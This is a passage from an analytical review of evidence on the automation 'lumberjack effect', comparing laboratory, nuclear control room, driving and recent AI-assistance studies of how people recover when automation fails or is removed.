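Endsley, like Onnasch and colleagues, assumes that automation harms recovery because it lowers situation awareness. In statistical terms, awareness would be a mediator, a variable through which automation affects recovery. To show this, an experimenter would need to find that more automation lowers awareness, that people with lower awareness recover worse even at the same degree of automation, and that the effect of automation on recovery shrinks once awareness is taken into account. Neither Berlin article reports such a test.

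The meta-analysis allows a rougher check, because six of its studies have a tau for both outcomes.

| Study | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris (1995) | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Endsley and Kaber (1999) | +0.03 | +0.60 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | 0 | 0 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | −1 | 0 |
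| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | −0.82 | −0.71 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.6, which is not significant with six studies. Without the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, the correlation would be about 0.9. The other five studies seem to support the awareness explanation well, but this exception matters because it is half of the evidence for the critical boundary.

Reichenbach and colleagues recorded how long students took to check a diagnosis, how much of the necessary information they looked at, and whether they followed the wrong diagnosis, but did not use SAGAT. None of these measures differed between the diagnosis and execution aids. Students in both groups were more careful at night, when they looked at 97 per cent of the necessary information, against 92 per cent during the day, and only one of 16 followed the wrong diagnosis, against seven of 16 during the day.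 The students with the execution aid therefore checked it more thoroughly at night and then had more trouble without it, so careful checking evidently did not preserve whatever they needed for manual work. Still, these measures show how closely people watched the aid, and someone can do that without knowing the state of the whole system, so awareness may have fallen without the experiment detecting it.

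The match between the two taus in the 2012 experiment is also less convincing than it looks. With four conditions, a tau of −0.71 means that a condition at one end of the ranking differed from three that tied. For awareness, that condition was most likely the group without an aid, since nearly all of its members diagnosed the critical fault correctly, while 18 of the 42 students with aids got it wrong. If so, awareness fell as soon as students had any aid, whereas recovery got worse only with the execution aid. Both outcomes have strongly negative taus, but the loss of awareness can hardly explain the worse recovery, because the two happened at different steps.

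Manzey and colleagues also found that people can have poor awareness even when they look at the right information. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error spent much longer. In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the execution aid, the researchers stopped the simulation just after each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had checked and seen. They concluded that people follow a wrong diagnosis for three reasons: they check too little, they look without taking the information in, or they notice the contradiction and trust the aid anyway. Better awareness would not help people in the third case.

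The most direct test of the explanation is to raise awareness while keeping the automation the same. Wickens presented results that come close to this, from two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have led to a conflict with another aircraft. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side. They had higher SAGAT scores, and their performance fell much less at this first failure than that of participants without the display.

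This is better evidence for a causal link than a correlation between studies, because the researchers changed what people could see and both awareness and recovery improved. But the display also showed what was wrong with the advice, so it may have helped people spot this error without improving their general understanding. The researchers also did not include a failing aid with a lower degree of automation for comparison. The result suggests that better information can reduce the harm from a failure. It does not show that a higher degree of automation causes harm by lowering awareness, and the capsule experiments give a reason to think that lost practice is part of the cause.

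## Does the tradeoff hold outside the laboratory?

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students who had just learned a simulated task. Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators train for years, usually work in crews, and deal with equipment that fails in more complicated ways than a laboratory aid. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the tradeoff carries over to them. In their main experiment, licensed nuclear crews handled a stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation and scored better on awareness at higher degrees. The experiment was too small, and its measure of awareness too unusual, to refute the lumberjack effect. But there is also little evidence from professionals to support the effect, and little of that evidence concerns recovery from a breakdown.

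### Four experiments without students

Only four of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled did not use students, and Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately. The table gives their description of each experiment and its taus from the meta-analysis, with a dash where there is no score.

| Experiment | Participants | Simulation | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
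|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | Full-scope simulator | +1 | – | – |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Military personnel with some relevant expertise | Laboratory simulator, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel working outside their expertise | Commercial simulator | −0.82 | – | 0 |

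The average tau for routine performance is +0.05 in these four experiments and +0.66 in the twelve student experiments that measured it. So even the routine gain, the best-supported part of the lumberjack effect, comes almost entirely from the student experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled results may guide design for simple work but see little evidence in them for complex work.

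The zeros in the table are weak evidence that automation made no difference, because the two military experiments were so small that real differences could easily have missed statistical significance and been counted as ties. Endsley rechecked the original results and found that several leaned in the expected direction. Calhoun's participants tended to be slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16).

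Endsley also describes Metzger and Parasuraman's result differently. Their 20 experienced controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid than without it when the aid worked (p = 0.01), but tended to do better without it when it was unreliable (p = 0.14). The first result is hard to reconcile with a routine tau of 0. If that tau were +1, the average for the four experiments would rise to +0.30. Endsley adds that the experiment did not measure awareness, so the 0 for awareness is presumably based on indirect evidence.

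Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment is also the only one of the four with a return-to-manual score. The pooled data on whether professionals recover worse after working with more automation therefore come from one experiment, which found no significant difference.

### Looking for lapses in nuclear control rooms

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies from 1998 to 2009. In the 2009 study, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed. None of the operators was used to automation that ran the whole plant. Researchers searched for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop, using awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs, interviews, and a button that a plant expert pressed while watching. They identified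 17 probable cases. After experts examined each one, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected lapses were absent. Every crew had high automation, so the study could not show whether less automation would have been better or worse.

The 1998 study raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a power plant as a whole may have no definite degree of automation to plot performance against. Two plant experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from the simulator's records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much manual work the operators did in their place. They could get almost any sorting, depending on the formula they used. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the degree of automation, but a power plant has controllers, protective systems and automatic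 sequences that all run at once.

The other two studies avoided this problem by varying one system, a computerised version of the procedures that operators follow step by step. In the first, routine work was more efficient when the computer did more of it (p < 0.014), but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The routine benefit is the half of the lumberjack pattern that student experiments also show most clearly. The participants were mostly engineers, according to one of Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, although their summary table calls them licensed operators. They worked alone and could ignore the computerised procedures. The reported test, F(2,10), fits about six participants who each tried all three conditions, which is very few for detecting a loss.

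### The stuck valve

The second procedure experiment became the best-known challenge to the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported it as a test of the model's predictions with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The article appeared online in 2019, but the data were from 2002, and the researchers who collected them had not designed the experiment to test the lumberjack effect.

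Eight crews of three licensed operators each worked through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and one at each of three degrees of automation. A scenario had three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour on a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves they control had closed. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could shut off the leak with a second valve, the block valve.
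2. A disturbance elsewhere, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump, brought the relief system into use. With one valve stuck, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again and called for the same response.

The stuck valve and the disturbance varied from scenario to scenario, and the researchers assigned the scenarios to the four conditions at random.

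Afterwards, operators completed the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), rating how important each of eight process parameters had been to the course of the scenario. Their awareness score measured how closely their ratings matched those that plant experts had set in advance. The researchers also recorded response time, task performance and workload, and asked operators how well they had cooperated with the automation and how much out-of-the-loop difficulty they had experienced.

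| Measure | With more automation | Overall test of the four conditions | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, task performance, workload | No significant difference | Not significant | – |
| Awareness (IPAQ) | Better | F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Rated out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12 | 0.20 |

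The last column is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the conditions account for after removing stable differences between people. It is calculated from the F values as 3F / (3F + 63). For awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning gave 0.30, which comes from a separate test for a steady rise across the four conditions (p = 0.01). Their figures for the two ratings match the overall tests. If all three are calculated the same way, awareness shows the smallest effect.

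The analysis used 63 error degrees of freedom, but eight crews in four conditions could supply at most 21, so each operator's answers were evidently counted separately. Members of a crew see the same events and talk to each other, so a test that treats their answers as independent tends to give significant results too easily. This weakens the evidence for both better awareness and worse ratings.

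### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues argue that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect properly, because the computerised procedures worked as designed throughout. They would have wanted the procedure system itself to stop working, suggest a wrong step, or leave out a critical fact about the relief system. The stuck valve was a fault in the plant, which the system helped crews to manage. More support from a system that keeps working might well help crews handle a fault better.

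Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the valve did stop the automation, because the next step of the procedure could not start until the valve had closed. Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, agrees and considers the situation typical of many real failures. On Flight 006, an engine similarly failed while the autopilot worked as designed. Anyone who excludes the nuclear experiment for this reason would also have to exclude Flight 006, one of the accidents that researchers used to introduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

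The objection still has some merit. On Flight 006, the autopilot masked the fault. The nuclear crews began the scenario with a test that gave them a chance to see the stuck valve, so even a crew that had paid little attention to the automation would have come across it. The experiment shows how crews deal with a visible fault under different degrees of automation, but it is weaker evidence of how they deal with one that automation conceals.

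Jamieson and Skraaning classified the result inconsistently. In 2018 they listed the experiment's performance score under routine performance, with a tau of 0. In the later article they treated it as failure performance and stated that the study had no measure of routine performance. Whether the study challenges the gain in routine performance or the loss in failure performance therefore depends on what counts as an automation failure.

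### Three kinds of failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that a narrow definition of automation failure, in which only the support system itself can fail, leaves out important accidents, while a broad one that includes any surprise or misconception explains too little. They proposed three main categories. The last column of the table gives an experiment that seems to fit each one.

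| Category | What goes wrong | Accident | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single automatic function stops or malfunctions | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments cost the crew a reliable airspeed reading | Navigation task: the expert system breaks down |
| Systemic failure | The automation follows its design but receives bad data, meets conditions its designers did not plan for, or masks a fault elsewhere | Boeing 737 MAX crashes: wrong sensor data set off an automatic function | Nuclear crews: a stuck valve halts the procedure |
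| Interaction breakdown | The automation behaves in a way that its users cannot see or understand, or gives misleading support | Asiana 214: a hidden mode of operation | Space capsule: the aid gives a wrong diagnosis |

Fifteen commentaries followed. One pointed out that the categories overlap, since misleading advice could also come from a programming error, which would make it an elementary failure. Endsley objected that the scheme mixes causes with effects and that nobody has shown that people respond differently to different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that this evidence was lacking and said they were running simulator experiments on systemic failures to collect it.

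The kind of failure may matter, because the aids in the capsule experiment differed in their effect on later manual control but not in how often students followed a wrong diagnosis. Onnasch and colleagues' return-to-manual figure covers only complete breakdowns, so it supports at most a claim about elementary failures.

None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual automation failure in laboratory experiments as realistic. In one, a psychologist who uses simulated air traffic control criticised his own experiments along with others. In such experiments, the automation typically fails a fixed number of times at random moments, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depends on circumstances, and experienced users learn when to step in. Experiments on students may therefore exaggerate how badly experts cope,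 but they may also understate it, because frequent failures keep participants alert.

### Did the crews understand the plant better?

An operator can know which parameters matter without knowing their current state, and SAGAT measures knowledge of the current state. Wickens and colleagues give the example of an operator who knows that a valve's state is important but not whether the valve is open or closed. They also suspect that the IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that operators answered after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened, and that the only documentation for the test was unpublished.

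General knowledge is unlikely to have produced the result, though, because the same operators worked under all four conditions and brought the same knowledge to each. Differences in knowledge between operators could obscure a trend but would not make scores rise with automation. Perhaps the automated procedures drew attention to the parameters that experts consider important, as the computer's choices may have done for urgent boxes in the box game. An operator could gain this kind of understanding and still be slow to notice that a valve had not closed.

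Jamieson and Skraaning defend the IPAQ questionnaire by pointing to its origins. Researchers at the same laboratory had earlier tracked how much operators looked at important displays, and in two studies these eye-tracking scores correlated with a freeze-probe test of awareness, at about 0.5 in magnitude. The IPAQ was an easier way to measure the same attention to important parameters. This support is indirect, because the correlation was found for the eye-tracking measure, not the questionnaire. Their better argument is that their critics are inconsistent, since Onnasch and colleagues accepted mistakes as a sign of low awareness, and mistakes are no more direct a measure than a questionnaire about importance.

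The operators' ratings favour the lumberjack model, since they reported worse cooperation and more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the model predicts performance, workload and awareness, not opinions, and that operators may have rated the automation poorly because it was unfamiliar or because they disliked it. Both explanations are plausible, but experienced operators may also sense that they would struggle with a worse fault, even though they managed this one. The experiment did not include a worse fault, so the ratings are a reason for concern but do not measure harm.

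### What eight crews can show

With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is large, about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their original test may have been weak. When they added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series, the effect of automation was still far from significant for response time (p = 0.78) and task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, but that applies only to effects at least as large as the one they assumed.

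One commentator recommended Bayesian statistics for such cases. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can support the absence of an effect, which a p-value cannot do. Suppose that, according to the lumberjack effect, crews should be 10 seconds slower with high automation, and an experiment finds that they are 3 seconds slower. (The numbers are invented.)

| Standard error of the difference | p-value | How much better "no effect" predicts the result |
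|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.55 | 2.2 times |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.23 | 25 times |

Neither difference is significant, but the first experiment provides almost no evidence either way, while the second provides strong evidence against a 10-second effect. On the scale the commentator used, a Bayes factor above 3 counts as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong. A full analysis would consider a range of possible effects instead of one, and Jamieson and Skraaning worry that choosing this range is subjective. Their concern is reasonable, but any claim that an effect is absent needs to specify how large the effect was expected to be. The lumberjack literature does not provide an expected size, because Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks.

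Repetition may also have hidden an effect. Every crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, and Endsley doubts that it surprised anyone after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that some crews found the block valve late or never, and that crews who had used it once did not always use it promptly the next time. This shows that the problem stayed difficult, but not that it stayed unexpected. People are generally worse at detecting a first automation failure than later ones, so each crew's first scenario would be the most revealing. But with eight crews and four conditions, only about two crews per condition can be compared in that scenario.

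Wickens and colleagues also object that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare a gain there with a loss after a failure. This matters less than their other criticisms because the strong version of the lumberjack claim concerns only results after a failure. Researchers can test it without a routine score, as Endsley and Kiris did.

Jamieson and Skraaning still warned designers in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that evidence for the lumberjack model in complex work is lacking. Endsley considers their standard of evidence too strict. She argues that automation makes lapses more likely but does not guarantee them, so a few experiments that don't find the effect are only weak evidence against the model. Yet a higher probability of lapses should still produce a difference in averages once enough crews have taken part, and if it never did, the claim would be wrong.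 The existing experiments with professionals are too few and too small to resolve the disagreement. Wickens and colleagues also call the question open.

### Evidence from other professionals

By contrast, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, found that awareness fell with more automation. They compared procedures at three levels of automation for handling nuclear emergencies, and more automation also brought better performance and a lower workload. The experiment used the same general kind of aid as Jamieson and Skraaning's, so computerised procedures do not always raise awareness. It provides no evidence about recovery after the aid fails.

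In one air traffic control simulation with operational hardware and software, certified controllers worked with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. Their awareness fell as automation increased and as traffic got heavier. The cockpit studies by Kaber and others suggest that automation also reduces pilots' awareness.

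These studies suggest that professionals also suffer the loss of awareness, and the improvement in the valve experiment looks like the exception. The studies provide less evidence about recovery from automation failures. The pilots faced a runway change rather than a failure, and the experiments on nuclear emergencies and flight strips did not switch the automation off. Trapsilawati's experiments come closer to testing recovery because the aid did give bad advice, but they varied the display rather than the degree of automation.

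Endsley argues that real accidents fill this gap. She reviewed a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and judged that 58 per cent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, 27 per cent involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 per cent involved trouble directing it. Some cases had more than one of these problems. The list shows that experienced crews get into this kind of trouble in real aircraft, and a simulator study of eight crews cannot disprove that. It does not show that the trouble grows with the degree of automation, which would require knowing how often crews with less automation lose awareness and how many accidents automation prevented.

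### Partly automated cars

Partial automation is in everyday use in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. These drivers are not professionals, get little or no training in supervising the system, and have no employer checking how they use it. Driving also requires continuous control while other activities compete for attention, and according to Endsley both conditions make the harm from high automation worse. She contrasts driving with the nuclear experiment, in which crews worked through a checklist. Jamieson and Skraaning object that their crews had plenty to do at once, because problems accumulated during each scenario. They also point out that the published lumberjack model makes no exception for checklists or for people with a single task. If the effect depends on such conditions, its defenders will have to specify them in advance and test them.

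Reported crashes of cars with automated steering and speed control fit Endsley's prediction, and she cites the benefits of driver aids that support awareness as part of the same pattern. But crash reports have the same weakness as the aircraft list. They show that some drivers do not take over in time. They don't show whether automation made those drivers less safe. To find that out, researchers would have to compare crash rates on similar roads with and without automation, and across cars with different degrees of it.

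Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis covers how drivers monitor partial automation but not how they cope when it fails. The two are probably connected, since studies have found that people with better awareness take back manual control sooner after an automation problem. But evidence that drivers' attention wanders does not show how much worse they do in an emergency, or whether the harm grows with the degree of automation.

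Experiments on takeovers cover only some of the ways driving automation can fail. A review of 164 studies of driving automation sorted 93 failure events into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. Eighty-two were interaction breakdowns, in which the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and 22 were takeovers that an elementary failure could explain, with some events counted as both. Only two studies examined systemic failures, such as bad weather that misleads a sensor, although drivers often meet bad weather. The reviewers suggested that researchers may choose the same few scenarios for convenience, or because they can only guess how new systems will fail.

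Degrees of automation are also hard to compare between cars. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 2016 version of the standard six-level scale for driving automation, published by the engineering body SAE, leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Two cars at the same level can therefore differ in whether a second system intervenes when the driver misses a hazard. Emergency braking may prevent the accident that would have revealed a driver's loss of awareness, but the same lapse would count as poor failure performance in a simulator without emergency braking.

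## Does the same tradeoff appear with today's AI tools?

People usually do better with a chatbot or an AI decision aid than without one, and several recent studies have found that they do worse once it is gone. It is less clear whether more help does more harm, because most researchers compare one AI tool with no tool. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, people who received one recommendation did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who received arguments for and against several options. Most of the other studies measured skills that people had never learned or might have lost, whereas Endsley measured situation awareness.

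### Automation for people without training

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI is a new case, unlike automation in a cockpit or a power plant, where designers decide which steps the machine takes over and operators have learned to do those steps by hand. A chatbot that drafts a reply to a legal letter covers all four stages of automation, since it gathers facts, interprets them, chooses a response and writes it. Nearly a billion people use such tools, on any subject, and few of them have any training. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes under these conditions. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) had already applied Bainbridge's argument to these tools, citing usability studies in which the tools made easy tasks easier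 and hard tasks harder.

Pak and colleagues also state that researchers established the classical effects "exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains". They are right about the bounded domains, but the operators were trained only in a loose sense. Most of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students, as did the large air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues. Those students had practised the simulated task, for a whole day in the capsule experiment, but they did not have years of experience. The participants in the older studies were therefore more like ordinary chatbot users than Pak and colleagues imply.

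Unlike the students in those simulations, who could do the task by hand before the automation took it over, a chatbot user may never have been able to do the task. Someone who cannot draft a contract cannot take over when the chatbot fails, and has little chance of spotting a bad clause.

The four-stage description also fits some uses better than others. The person still has to send the letter, unless they use an agent, a program that carries out steps on its own. They can also ask the chatbot to explain the law and then write the reply themselves. Chatbot users choose the degree of automation with every request, which plant operators cannot do. To measure the effect of a higher degree, researchers have to assign it to users. Otherwise, the study compares the kinds of people who ask for different amounts of help.

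### What a fair test needs

A study can test the lumberjack effect in AI tools by assigning people to at least two degrees of AI help and measuring their work when the AI is wrong or has been taken away. Adding an unaided group shows whether the help was worth having, but comparing only AI with no AI cannot show whether more help makes people do worse in those situations.

Much of the research on AI advice does not vary the degree of automation. The studies of systems that explain their output discussed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) tested only recommendations (levels 4 and 5 of the ten-level scale). Even studies at the same level disagreed about whether experts follow wrong advice too readily. Other experiments plant errors but vary something other than the degree of automation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing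 Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment that put mistakes into an AI's writing plans and drafts and compared ways of making people think before accepting the AI's output. Every participant had to use the AI, so the experiment has no unaided group.

### Arguments or a recommendation

The closest thing to a fair test concerns illegal posts on social media. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people who report a post have to explain why it is illegal, which most users lack the legal knowledge to do. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people in Germany go through a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and choose the provision that each illegal post violated. They assigned 150 people to each of three conditions:

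- No AI help.
- One provision, which the AI had already highlighted, with a short reason.
- Arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted.

Offering several options is near the bottom of the ten-level scale and recommending one is level 4, so the condition that recommended one option had the higher degree of automation. Everyone with AI help got correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other. Sekwenz and colleagues planted the errors, so the results do not depend on how good a particular model was.

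| Share who chose the right provision | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Difference | 40.7 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI was right, people with the recommendation also decided faster, with a median of 204 seconds versus 236, but their lead in accuracy was not statistically significant. The accuracy gap when the AI was wrong is far too large to be chance. This roughly fits the lumberjack claim about bad advice, with the higher degree of automation bringing a small gain in routine use and a large loss when it fails.

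From the table, we can also roughly estimate when each kind of help is better. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, accuracy is 86.7 − 40.7e with the recommendation and 82.0 − 8.0e with the arguments. These are equal when e is about 0.14, so on these numbers the recommendation is better only if the AI errs less than about one time in seven. The true break-even point could be quite different, since the routine gain of 4.7 points is so uncertain.

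The arguments helped most when the AI suggested a provision that was wrong but close to the right one. Sekwenz and colleagues' models show almost no advantage when the suggested provision was irrelevant, evidently because people could reject it without help. The paper says the advantage was present for every kind of error, but the odds ratio is 10.96 for near misses and is multiplied by 0.07 for irrelevant provisions, which gives about 0.8.

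Several features of the experiment limit what it shows. The recommended provision was already highlighted, so some people may have left the default in place, and a recommendation without a default might do less harm. Half of the advice on illegal posts was wrong, and people had no time to build the trust that comes with long use. Sekwenz and colleagues tested for differences in accuracy only between the two AI groups, so their tests do not show whether people with bad advice did worse than people working on their own.

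They did compare the written reasons that people in all three groups gave for their reports. If weighing arguments improves understanding, as the passive-processing account suggests, the group that saw arguments should have given better reasons. Two coders rated the reasons, and their ratings did not differ reliably between any of the groups. (According to the abstract, a single recommendation can degrade the reasons compared with unaided reporting, but the results do not support this.) Everyone already had to mark the legal elements of the offence on the form, which may have hidden a difference.

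More help from an AI can make its errors easier to catch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a probability, an expert's explanation or a language model's explanation. People with the model's explanations agreed most often with correct answers (89.2 per cent) and recovered most often from wrong ones (47.5 per cent). Their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, against 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

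These figures imply that the AI was right about 60 per cent of the time, so people who saw only its answer would have done better by always accepting it. The result does not contradict Sekwenz and colleagues, because the AI gave one answer in every condition and the explanations only added material for checking it. But it suggests that the amount of help is a poor guide to the harm unless one also considers what the person can still check.

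### Agents that plan and act

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied how much of a task an AI agent did alone. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday jobs, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Depending on the group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far behind current ones, and its initial plans were faulty for three of the six jobs.

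He et al. found that involving people could fix an AI agent's faulty plans and its mistakes in carrying them out. It also increased people's mental load, lowered their confidence and, in some tasks, made the plan worse. Editing a plan that was already correct could not improve it but could damage it. Involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent, which He et al. attributed to plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

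This result is useful for deciding whether to let an agent run unattended, but it is weak evidence about how people perform. People in the fully automatic group could not correct anything, so the failures there were the agent's own. The lumberjack claim is about people who can step in but do so badly. The two middle groups also cannot be ranked by degree of automation, since one automated the planning and the other automated the acting.

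### Skills that people never learned

The field experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, meets both requirements. Nearly a thousand high school pupils practised mathematics, some of them with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. One group had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a second had a tutor that gave hints and seldom the answer, and a third had only ordinary materials such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton, an outlet of the researchers' business school. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum.

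During practice, pupils with the answering chatbot scored 48 per cent better than pupils without AI, and pupils with the hinting tutor scored 127 per cent better. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the answering chatbot did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the hinting tutor largely avoided this drop.

The loss after the AI was removed fits the lumberjack claim, because the tool that did more of the work left pupils worse off. The practice scores do not fit, since they were higher with the tool that did less of the work. One reason is that the tools differed in more than hinting. Teachers had contributed material to the tutor, while the answering chatbot gave some flawed answers, which pupils copied without understanding, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. If the chatbot had always been right, the answering group would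 presumably have had the higher practice scores, but might have learned no more.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). That is 15 per cent of the maximum, although Shen and Tamkin give 17 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to check an AI's work.

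The AI group was not significantly faster, so on average there was a loss without a clear gain. There was some benefit, since everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not. In a 20-person pilot, the AI group had been significantly faster, but Shen and Tamkin traced much of the other group's delay to trouble with Python syntax and added syntax hints for the main study.

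Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been writing code for at least seven years. So the loss is not limited to new programmers, although all the participants were new to this library.

Shen and Tamkin offered all the AI users the same level of help and let them choose how to use it. They then watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns of use.

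| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
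| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people with the highest scores let the assistant write their code, but so did the four who scored 39 per cent, so these results don't rank degrees of automation from safe to unsafe. The two groups differed in the questions they asked afterwards. However, the groups are tiny, and people who want to understand a library probably both ask more questions and score better. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which take less effort to direct than a chat assistant, but they did not test one.

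### Taking the AI away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. The first tested people on fractions, which most adults have already learned. Everyone worked through twelve problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a person could get the right answer with a one-word request. They then removed the sidebar and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and the control group 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

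Most of that gap may come from how participants were excluded. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this check without knowing any fractions. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group 6 of 191, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. To address this, Liu and colleagues screened people with a test beforehand in the second experiment, which had 585 participants after exclusions. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 per cent for the control group (p = 0.02), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

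The second experiment is a good test of sudden withdrawal, and a loss of 6 points after about ten minutes is notable. It is unlikely that anyone forgot how to multiply fractions in that time. Liu and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect immediate answers and were less willing to struggle. The control group had also just solved eleven problems by hand, and people get better at fractions with practice. Missed practice was the likeliest explanation in the capsule experiment too. The unaided group also had the same advantage as in the navigation experiment, since it had no AI to lose. (The researchers removed a sidebar of worked examples from the control group at the same moment, but that only matches the change on the screen.)

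Liu and colleagues assigned people to have access to an AI or not, but did not assign how much they used it. In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for those who had not used the AI at all. The control group solved 77 per cent. Having access to an AI without using it is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the people who did not use it were probably better or more determined from the start, even though scores on the short preliminary test did not differ significantly. Similar initial differences could explain the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

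### Doctors who already had the skill

Strictly speaking, only people who were once good at a task can lose skill at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems help by detecting polyps during the examination. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) found in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* that this assistance increased the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, by 12.5 per cent.

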